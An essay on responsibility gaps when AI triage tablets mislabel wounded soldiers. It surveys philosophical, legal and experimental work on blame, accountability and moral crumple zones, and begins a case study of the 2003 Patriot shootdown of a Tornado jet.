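1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some learned systems behave in ways that nobody who built, deployed or used them could control or foresee.
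3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when such a system causes harm, nobody is responsible.
5. Someone ought to answer for the harm all the same.
6. So the system creates a responsibility gap.

Matthias defends the second premise by describing how programming has changed. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date, and it will inevitably make some mistakes as it learns.

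One of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, is close to triage. It is intended for places without an experienced pathologist, and armies want triage tablets for much the same reason. Its designers made it unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmers are not to blame when a false alarm harms a healthy patient, because they chose the less dangerous kind of error. An expert cannot check every result either, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

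Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict the choices of a system that learns, and they may have warned the buyer about this. The commander who launched it did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow argues from the ethics of war that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that his family is entitled to know who that person was and what their reasons were. He concludes that using the weapon is unethical if nobody can accept that responsibility.

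Few people would dispute the third premise for a triage tablet. The disagreement is about the second and the fifth.

### More than one thing can be missing

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that when a machine causes harm, people may want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. People who have been hurt tend to look for a culprit. Danaher cites evidence that all human societies punish, that people in experiments will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they fit the punishment to the offender's blameworthiness. But on Danaher's account, a person deserves retribution only for harm caused intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence, and simple negligence is not enough. The makers of a machine will often have been careless at most, and in a large team each person's share of the blame is small. With nobody who deserves punishment,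 people may settle on a scapegoat, such as a medic who becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

However, an American court-martial can convict on simple negligence, so the comrade's parents could see someone convicted who, by Danaher's standard, does not deserve retributive punishment.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers several things and that AI can weaken each of them in a different way:

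| Gap | What is missing | In triage |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The comrade dies because of a wrong label, and everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | The medic cannot tell the comrade's family why the tablet called him expectant |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a public forum | The army cannot explain the ranking to an inquiry because the developer keeps the software secret |
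| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | The official who issues the tablets assumes that somebody else has checked how the sensors fail |

One of these gaps can exist without the others. A tribunal could clear the medic of all blame, and the medic would still be unable to explain the death to the family. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis because neither she nor the software's designers know exactly how the software separates sick patients from healthy ones.

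They also point out that responsibility gaps can arise without learning machines, because large bureaucracies and long chains of contractors produce them as well. In the invented case, too, the loose chest sensor is an ordinary hardware fault, and the tablet need not have learned anything since it left the factory. A developer can foresee that sensors will come loose, so Matthias's second premise is false of the faulty sensor, at least in its simplest form. Anyone who wants to find a gap has to look elsewhere in the chain or change the facts of the case.

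### How triage differs from weapons

Sparrow's aircraft chooses and attacks its target without anyone's approval, whereas the medic decides whether to accept the tablet's advice. Sparrow concedes that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term. But he says that when a fighter pilot relies on a computer to sort radar signals into friends and enemies and the sorting is wrong, it is not obvious that the pilot is responsible for the result. The medic with a faulty sensor is in a similar position.

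*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) raises the same doubt about hospitals. Its example is AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis for each four-hour period. A doctor controls the final choice but not the recommendation, and does not know precisely how the software arrived at it. Habli and colleagues argue that the software adds little if doctors work out the treatment for themselves, but that doctors who accept its advice blindly have even less control and understanding than before.

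A quick check for obvious errors is a compromise, as one of their examples shows. Electronic records cannot capture some of the fluid a patient loses, so the software may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. A doctor can see that this is wrong without recalculating the dose. Human approval therefore closes the responsibility gap only when there is a visible warning sign.

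The harm is also different, because Sparrow's aircraft kills people who would otherwise have lived, while the comrade was already dying of a wound from the enemy. Nobody decided to kill him, so Sparrow's argument from respect does not apply directly. But an army that sends soldiers into danger owes them care, and the comrade's family can reasonably ask why he went without it. In triage, the fifth premise is therefore more plausible as a demand for an answer than for punishment.

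Someone might also have died whatever the medic chose. If all three casualties needed immediate treatment, any ranking would have left two waiting, and a death among those two would not be evidence of an error. A wrong label matters because it can change who dies or lead to more deaths than a better order of treatment would have.

Finally, medics without software make mistakes too, and people don't speak of a responsibility gap when a tired medic honestly misjudges a wound. Suppose that unaided medics wrongly leave ten treatable casualties in every 100, and that medics with the tablet leave six. Some of the six might have lived without the tablet, and their families have a real grievance. But an army that withheld the tablets to avoid those deaths would lose four more people in every 100 to errors that attract less attention.

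### When is a risk tolerable?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison to defend autonomous weapons. They start with a bridge that engineers design to carry a certain load and withstand a certain flood. An official inspects it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it collapses in conditions it should have survived, the engineers, the official or the driver must be responsible. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, and building for such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level", and hold that nobody is blameworthy for failures in conditions beyond it.

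They set two conditions for weapons. The risk to civilians must be lower than with an entirely human force, and as low as the technology allows. The natural equivalent for triage is that casualties must be safer with the tablet than with an unaided medic, and that the developer must have removed every error it feasibly could.

The first condition is stricter than a comparison of averages. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and cuts deaths to 20. Another cuts deaths to 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller accept that the second policy is objectionable despite the lower total, because nobody can justify it to the million people whose risk it raises. They would allow a policy that helps some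 people more than others, as long as everyone gains and no fairer policy is available.

A triage tablet could fail this test even if its average error rate was good. The tablet in the earlier example wrongly leaves six treatable casualties in 100, compared with ten for unaided medics. If a tenth of the casualties were prisoners, who arrive without sensors, the tablet's error rate might be 4% for the army's own soldiers and 24% for prisoners, which averages 6%. The prisoners would be more than twice as likely to be wrongly left as they would be without the tablet.

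The second condition applies to the comrade's sensor. If the developer could cheaply have made the screen show "no reliable signal", the risk was not as low as the technology allowed. The death is then one of those that the designers and inspectors had a duty to prevent.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this reasoning comes close to assuming its conclusion. They agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable when everyone has met a reasonable standard of care, but lawyers disagree about how to set that standard for AI. The objection has less force in triage than elsewhere, because the unaided medic provides a baseline for comparison.

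However, it is hard to measure the tablet against that baseline. Simpson and Müller observe that one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the malaria drug mefloquine is within its tolerance level, because that requires counting side effects across everyone who takes it. Triage errors are also hard to count, because a casualty marked expectant goes without treatment and usually dies, so the record appears to confirm the label. Unless doctors review the wounds afterwards, wrong expectant labels will stay hidden and the army cannot say that the comrade's death was tolerable.

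### Can the commander answer for a risk?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that commanders lack control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. A commander who launches an autonomous drone may not control whether it bombs a particular column of troops, but does control whether anybody faces the risk of a wrongful bombing. Himmelreich thinks this control helps make the commander responsible.

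The same is true, up to a point, of a commander who issues triage tablets. The commander can know that sensors will fail on some men, though not which ones, and that no tablet error will kill anyone if the tablets are not issued.

Himmelreich limits the claim, though, to cases in which deploying the system carries a risk of harm and not deploying it carries none. Triage is different, because without tablets the casualties face the medics' own mistakes. The commander chooses between two risks and might choose the smaller one, so the commander is not blameworthy just for making the choice, but does have to explain it. Himmelreich allows for this, since he says that a responsible person is not always blameworthy and may instead owe an explanation and perhaps an apology. On this reading of his reply, someone is answerable for the comrade's death even if everyone acted well.

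Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a conflict. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. For triage, the surgeon general of a service might accept responsibility for every tablet that gives advice. The family of a patient who died would then know whom to ask, and the surgeon general would have a strong reason to read the test reports. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and it would be unjust to punish a surgeon general who had taken every precaution, even if they had agreed to be responsible.

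### Does a gap exist, and would it matter?

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technology. Blame is only one of these practices, and people can also respond to a harmful machine by correcting it or restricting its use. His argument is convincing on prevention. An army that withdraws a faulty tablet after the comrade's death could save the next casualty, but it has not given the family anyone who can account for the death or regret it.

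In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) challenges people who worry about responsibility gaps to say more clearly when they arise and why they are bad. He considers two reasons for concern, bad consequences and the just-war rule that Sparrow relies on, and rejects both.

The just-war rule is easier to set aside in triage, because Sparrow states it as a rule about killing enemies and civilians. The worry about consequences is more serious. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. This could well be true of an engineer or procurement official who will never meet a casualty. But an army could create other incentives by publishing error rates, refusing to renew a contract, or making a developer pay for each failure whether or not anyone was at fault. The harm from a culpability gap depends largely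 on whether such incentives exist.

The most recent replies, from 2026, focus more on how people in armed forces behave than on whether the conditions for blame are met. Filler thinks the main ethical danger is that commanders will treat AI as "a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment". On this view, commanders create a gap when they give up that responsibility. Scharf and Bazzy offer a legal counterpart in their idea of "digital subordinates", under which people would answer for software they should have supervised.

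Filler's point applies well to a commander who forbids overrides, or who cancels training on sensor faults and then says the software made the decision. In both cases a human gave up control they could have kept. The point is less helpful for an error that no supervision would have revealed. The commander's only decision then was whether to use the tool, and that decision may have been sound.

### Telling a gap from an accident

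Believers in responsibility gaps accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

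Himmelreich's definition of a gap offers a way to tell the two apart. A gap exists when a system that can make decisions, but cannot be responsible for them, does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would have been. (A very simple tablet might not count as making decisions at all, in which case its failures belong with collapsing bridges.)

In the comrade's case, imagine that the advice came from an experienced doctor on the radio, who could see only the sensor readings, instead of from the tablet. If the readings were false but steady and plausible, and the doctor said "expectant", nobody would hold the doctor responsible for a fault that was invisible from the readings. Putting software in the doctor's place therefore does not create a gap in responsibility. The death is an accident as far as that decision is concerned, although someone may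 still be at fault for the sensor.

Now suppose that the signal dropped out several times in the minute before the label appeared. A competent doctor would have asked the medic to check the sensor, and a doctor who failed to ask would be at fault. The tablet did not prompt the medic to check, but it cannot be at fault. The person who decided how the tablet should handle a signal that drops out is responsible if a careful designer would have foreseen the problem.

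How often the harm occurs also matters. Devitt (2022), writing about civilian deaths caused by humans and AI working together, uses Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents and systemic harm, which results from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that people wrongly classify systemic harm as accidental. The first death from an unknown sensor fault may be a genuine accident. If the army keeps no record of it and four more casualties die in the same way, the later deaths result from how the army works, and the people who could have changed that bear some responsibility.

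Devitt's conditions for blame support this. To be blamed, a person must know the situation, be able to intervene and be free to decide. A person whom others misinformed is normally excused, but not one whose own actions kept them uninformed. This excuses the medic, who trusted a false reading, but not an official who arranged never to receive error reports.

### When each fault is too small for the law

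A legal gap is a different problem. Here people deserve some blame, but no offence fits what any of them did.

Suppose that three safeguards stood between the comrade and a wrong label. The developer could have made the screen show signal failures, the approving official could have warned units about loose sensors, and the medical officer could have taught medics to check them. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time when the person behind it is careful and 50% of the time when that person is careless, and the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is then:

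- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, if everyone is careful;
- 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, if one person is careless;
- 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 8, if all three are careless.

Each of them might reasonably have believed that the other two were being careful and that their own lapse raised the risk only to 1 in 200, which would not have looked grave. Together, the three lapses raised it to 1 in 8, which is 125 times what it should have been.

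All three are morally responsible, each for a modest failing that contributed to a death. But criminal courts judge each defendant on their own fault, and cannot convict one person for the combined failings of all three. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe this "problem of many hands", which predates AI.

The size of the legal gap depends on how much fault the law requires. American military law leaves a fairly small one, since simple negligence is enough for dereliction of duty. A court-martial could convict the medical officer if there was a clear duty to teach the sensor check, but it normally could not try the developer's engineers or, if a civilian, the approving official. English law leaves a larger gap, because three ordinary lapses do not amount to gross negligence by anyone.

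War-crimes law leaves the largest gap. A 2021 article by Marta Bo in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* examined the mens rea for the war crime of attacking civilians. People who deploy an autonomous weapon will more often risk hitting civilians than aim at them, so whether there is a gap depends on whether the Rome Statute's wording, "intentionally directing" an attack against civilians, can cover such risk-taking. A similar offence in Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read to include recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo.

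Bo's question is helpful for triage because it locates the difficulty in people's state of mind rather than in the machines. The people who supply a faulty triage tablet are even further from intent than those who deploy a weapon, because they want the casualties to live. Even if war-crimes law were read to include recklessness, it would not cover the three careless people in the example, and neither would command responsibility. This is a gap in war-crimes law only in that the law does not treat carelessness as a war crime.

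The law can require someone to pay compensation for a death without resolving whether anyone is morally responsible for it. Danaher notes that strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, could ensure that people harmed by a machine are compensated. A developer that paid the comrade's family under such a rule would have met its legal obligation, but the payment would not change how blameworthy anyone was.

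### What remains when there was no warning sign

In the variant with no warning sign, the medic is not to blame. Whether anyone else is responsible depends on what happened earlier. The fourth row below covers a different case, in which the sensor works but the software is wrong.

| What went wrong | Who is morally at fault | Likely criminal result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approving official read that sensors come loose and sent no warning | The official | Possibly dereliction, if the official is in the armed forces | Perhaps an offence, if the official is a civilian |
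| The developer, the official and the medical officer were each slightly careless | All three, to a modest degree | At most dereliction for those in uniform | An offence that reflects their combined part in the death |
| A carefully tested sensor failed in a way nobody had seen before | Nobody | None | Nothing, because this is a blameless accident |
| The sensor worked, but a learned program misjudged the comrade in a way no practicable test would have revealed | Nobody, if the tablet met Simpson and Müller's two conditions | None | An explanation of the label |

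The case in the fourth row is the best candidate for the responsibility gap that Matthias had in mind. The medic couldn't detect the error, the developer couldn't predict it, and the commander had good evidence that the tablet would save lives overall.

Even here, probably no blame is missing. A competent doctor can also misjudge a wounded man after a careful examination, and people do not normally think the doctor deserves punishment. Under Himmelreich's test, the software has not created a gap in culpability if a human would not have been culpable for the same mistake.

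But the doctor could say what had misled her. She might have taken the man's shallow breathing for a sign of a chest injury he did not have. His family could understand that, and other doctors could learn from it. If the program's reasoning is opaque, neither the medic nor the developer can give a similar explanation. The official who approved the tablet can show the family its error rate and explain why it seemed likely to save more soldiers than it lost. That explains why the army used the program, but not why the program marked their son expectant.

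The remaining gap is therefore one of moral accountability, in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's sense. It is narrower than the gap Matthias described, though it may be the one that troubles a family most. Developers can reduce it by building tablets that show which readings led to a label and keep those readings for later review. The army can reduce it by investigating the death. Once an investigation finds the pattern behind the error, another death from it will be foreseeable, and an official who has read the findings and done nothing will be in the position described in the first row.

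## Does blame settle on the person nearest the patient?

When a patient dies after being given the wrong triage label, people may unfairly blame the medic, who was at the scene and made the last decision, while those who designed, approved and issued the tablet may be thousands of miles away. Experiments with mock jurors only partly support this worry. They suggest that people are fairly forgiving of a doctor who follows bad advice from AI, and harsher on one who rejects good advice.

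### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology. An operator is in a moral crumple zone only if they had little control over what went wrong and people blamed them anyway.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, so the operators relied on the level in a tank that stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on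 human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the press gave much less attention to the control room's designers and to managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how official approval can shift blame onto the operator. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. An army could approve a triage tablet on similar terms, as "decision support" that a medic is free to reject. Any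 wrong label a medic accepted would then look like the medic's failure.

Elish doesn't claim that blame always settles on the nearest person. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. An error on the screen suggested to the technician that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents. The technicians also could not have known about the fault, except from patients who felt pain. A medic with no warning sign is in much the same position, so Elish's counterexample gives some reason to think that this medic would escape blame.

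### Liability sinks and "cooked apples"

Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain how the law of England and Wales could produce a similar result. A patient harmed by AI advice can sue the developer under product liability law, but must prove a defect in software that even experts may not understand. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. But the employer is normally liable only if the clinician was at fault, so lawyers have a reason to build the case around the clinician, even if the developer made the more serious mistake.

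Smith, Birchley and Ives argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if the employer pays, and that developers have less reason to make their software safe if they never face the consequences. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in harmful errors can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Learning from the mistake can help them cope, but that is difficult if nobody can explain why the software was wrong.

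Even where troops cannot sue over their care, a military prosecutor has a similar incentive to pursue the medic, because it is easier to prove that the medic did not feel for a pulse than that a program was flawed.

Devitt applies the idea to military operators who use AI to choose targets. Armed forces often attribute civilian deaths to a few "bad apples". Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whose organisation has put them where they cannot decide well, and she expects society to punish them because it wants someone to be accountable. Her main addition is that operators may also blame themselves. A medic cleared by every tribunal may still believe that they killed their comrade. Devitt thinks armed forces should try to prevent this kind of moral injury.

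She proposes interviewing people who work with such systems about when they felt responsible, capable and free to use their own judgement. If medics in training said they did not feel free to reject a label, their commander would know about the problem before anyone died.

Elish, Lawton and Devitt give good reasons to expect misplaced blame, but they don't measure how common it is. Elish chose her two main cases because they show blame falling on operators. Experiments are a better guide to how people usually assign blame, although they use invented cases.

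### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. Software recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of the responses, mostly because participants failed comprehension questions about the story.

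Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American malpractice cases often go to a jury. The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means participants judged the decision more reasonable.

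| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

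All four groups gave their lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, which favours following the software when it recommends what most doctors would do. When the software recommended something unusual, the Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the advice, and the later groups showed no clear preference.

No group clearly favoured rejecting the advice. Some legal scholars had expected rejection to be safer when the advice was unusual. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they argued that doctors who want to avoid liability should use AI only to confirm what they already plan to do.

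The penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller in the second American sample, at 0.71 points compared with 1.90 in the first. The two studies worded the question differently, so this doesn't prove that Americans have become more tolerant of doctors who disagree with AI.

These experiments have important limits as evidence about a medic. They used one cancer case with no time pressure, and the participants heard no lawyers or expert witnesses. Participants rated only the doctor's decision, so the ratings don't show how they would have divided blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

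Research on radiologists also suggests that disagreeing with AI is risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran with more than 1,300 participants. Participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Bernstein said this could leave the radiologist worse off than if no AI had been used. According to Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had made the same mistake, and telling them how often the AI was wrong also reduced perceived liability.

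In a follow-up, the researchers varied how many times the radiologist read a brain scan. AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly reported no bleeding. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist was at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports a sample of 282 people. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

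The radiologist reached the same wrong answer in both versions, so the 22-point difference came from how much care jurors thought the radiologist had taken. A medic who overrides a tablet's advice might get similar credit for examining the casualty again and recording what they found.

### Does blame move to the machine, its makers or the institution?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for a moral crumple zone. In four experiments with about 1,800 people in total, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants held the human employee more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14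 points on a 100-point scale and appeared even when participants imagined being the employee.

The researchers think this happens because people see AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and so assume that the person working with it had more freedom to act. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and all four experiments concerned bank loans. A medic under fire has much less freedom than a loan officer, and people might take that into account.

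Other research gives mixed results. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found in an experiment that when someone followed selfish advice, people held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI adviser, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7. A medic who followed a doctor's advice over the radio might therefore share the blame more easily than one who followed a tablet, but the difference is tiny. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes two studies of cars with conflicting results. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared a car and both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more.

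An experiment with a simulated drone comes closer to the variant in which orders forbid overrides. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised an autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible responses, but an AI system left some participants with only four, two or one. The number of choices the AI removed did not affect how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were. If medics reacted similarly, forbidding overrides would not lead them to place more responsibility on the developer. However, the experiment measured the views of the people in control, and a dead patient's family might judge responsibility differently.

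Some evidence suggests that blame shifts to institutions. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while doctors more often point to developers and institutions. It also cites experimental work in which institutions attracted more blame after harm involving AI. The comrade's family might therefore blame the army for issuing the tablet, but they would not necessarily blame the medic any less, since people can blame both.

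### How fear of blame could lead medics to defer

Someone dies in both the variant with no warning sign and the override variant, and the medic may have acted in good faith in either. If people judge medics as Tobia and colleagues' participants judged doctors, they will be more forgiving of the medic who followed the tablet than of the one who overrode it, at least when the tablet's advice looked like normal practice.

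A simple calculation shows how this could affect decisions. Suppose that a medic has a 30% chance of being blamed for a death after following wrong advice, and a 60% chance after rejecting correct advice. Suppose also that either mistake costs one life. If the medic is 60% sure that the tablet is wrong:

- following the tablet carries a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% risk of blame;
- overriding it carries a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% risk of blame.

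Overriding the tablet gives the better chance of saving a life, but following it is safer for the medic. With these invented figures, a medic who cared only about saving lives would override the tablet when more than half sure that it was wrong, while one who cared only about avoiding blame would need to be at least two-thirds sure.

Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment did not match the software's, but they did not think following the software would protect them either. One psychiatrist said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A medic who believes that will be less tempted to defer to the software than the calculation suggests.

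If medics are wrong more often than the tablet when the two disagree, more deference to the tablet will save lives. Deferring is most dangerous when the medic knows something the sensors cannot detect, such as that the comrade is talking. In those cases, fear of blame would reinforce automation bias.

The law treats a medic who overrides the tablet for a clinical reason more leniently than the mock jurors did. Court-martial panel members are also service members, who may understand the pressure better than a sample of the public would. But a medic who has never been told this may still follow the tablet to avoid blame, so a commander who wants medics to use their judgement should explain this during training.

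### When the medic did have control

The strongest objection to applying Elish's idea to triage is that medics often do have control. If the comrade is talking and has a strong pulse, and the medic has time to look again, it is right to blame the medic for not doing so.

Smith and colleagues consider the objection that the clinician makes the final decision and so should catch any error. They reply that hospitals would use such software only because it can process information in ways a clinician cannot, which makes its mistakes hard to spot. Their reply is convincing when the tablet combines several readings into a label and there is no warning sign. It is much less convincing when the casualty is talking, because a tablet that reads chest sensors is no better than a medic at detecting speech.

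A medic who overrides the algorithm has even more control, and it is fair to criticize a careless override. Elish's description fits best when the medic is ordered to follow the algorithm, because the commander has taken away the medic's authority to change the label but left the medic beside the patient.

Even when a medic deserves some blame, an investigation that stops there can miss other causes. The medic who ignored a talking man may have been careless, but the sensor also failed, and it will fail again if nobody fixes it. Elish makes the same point about Three Mile Island, where the operators' mistakes were real but explained only part of the accident.

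Lawton and colleagues suggest instead that software could show the likely results of each treatment and leave the recommendation to the clinician. A triage tablet might show a casualty's chance of survival with and without a tourniquet, so that the medic makes a real decision and can more fairly answer for it. But Smith and colleagues doubt this solves the problem, because a clinician who cannot see how the software calculated a probability has to take that on trust too. A medic with three casualties may also have no time to compare numbers.

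### Does responsibility make people more careful?

Another argument for holding medics responsible is that it keeps them alert. If they could always blame the tablet, they might stop checking its advice. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most of the British clinicians, administrators and developers interviewed thought that clinicians should ultimately be responsible for patients' outcomes, although many disagreed about how much responsibility developers and healthcare organisations should share.

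Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether responsibility improves performance. They randomly assigned doctors to four groups and included 24 from each in the final analysis. Every doctor diagnosed ten written cases. After seeing a chatbot's diagnosis for each case, they could change their own if the two differed. One group had full responsibility, another shared it equally with the AI's developers, and a third was reminded of its responsibility when a doctor disagreed with the chatbot. The control group received no special instructions about responsibility.

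Doctors with full responsibility got 59.6% of diagnoses right, almost the same as the control group's 59.2%. Those who shared responsibility equally got 49.6% right, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were correct. Doctors who received reminders did best, at 71.7%.

These results give limited support to the argument for last-person responsibility. Doctors with full responsibility did better than those who shared it equally, so telling medics that the developer will take half the blame might make them less careful. But doctors with full responsibility did no better than those under the ordinary arrangement, which suggests that threatening medics with more blame would achieve little. The groups were small, and Liu and Wu did not report separately how doctors performed when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a medic's vigilance matters most.

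A tablet could copy the reminders by prompting the medic to look again whenever its label differed from the medic's first assessment. The medic would need to be able to skip the prompt while controlling another casualty's bleeding.

Blame can also stop people from reporting problems. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a 2026 survey on triage software, recommends that hospitals make it safe for nurses to report AI output that does not fit the patient, since the nurses remain responsible for the final decision. The survey cannot show that this would prevent errors, but the reasoning applies to the army too. A medic who expects punishment for nearly accepting a false label may reattach the sensor and tell nobody, so the commander never learns that the sensors come loose.

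## Who was punished after comparable deaths?

A medic's risk of punishment depends partly on whom armed forces have punished before. No known prosecution concerns algorithmic triage advice, so the nearest evidence comes from deaths that partly resemble the comrade's, in which equipment misled its operators, a patient did not get the right care, or a crew attacked the wrong building. In the seven cases below, most of the people penalised lost a post or received a letter on their record. Courts-martial convicted three people of dereliction of duty over the deaths but convicted nobody of homicide.

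### The Patriot crew that had a minute to decide

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The case closely resembles that of the faulty chest sensor.

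The Tornado carried a transponder, a device that answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. It had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew did not know it was not working. As the jet descended towards its base, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the operators' screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

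The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and included little on recognising false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

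The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, when it should have been limited to the threat from Iraq. Another was that the battery had not loaded one of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

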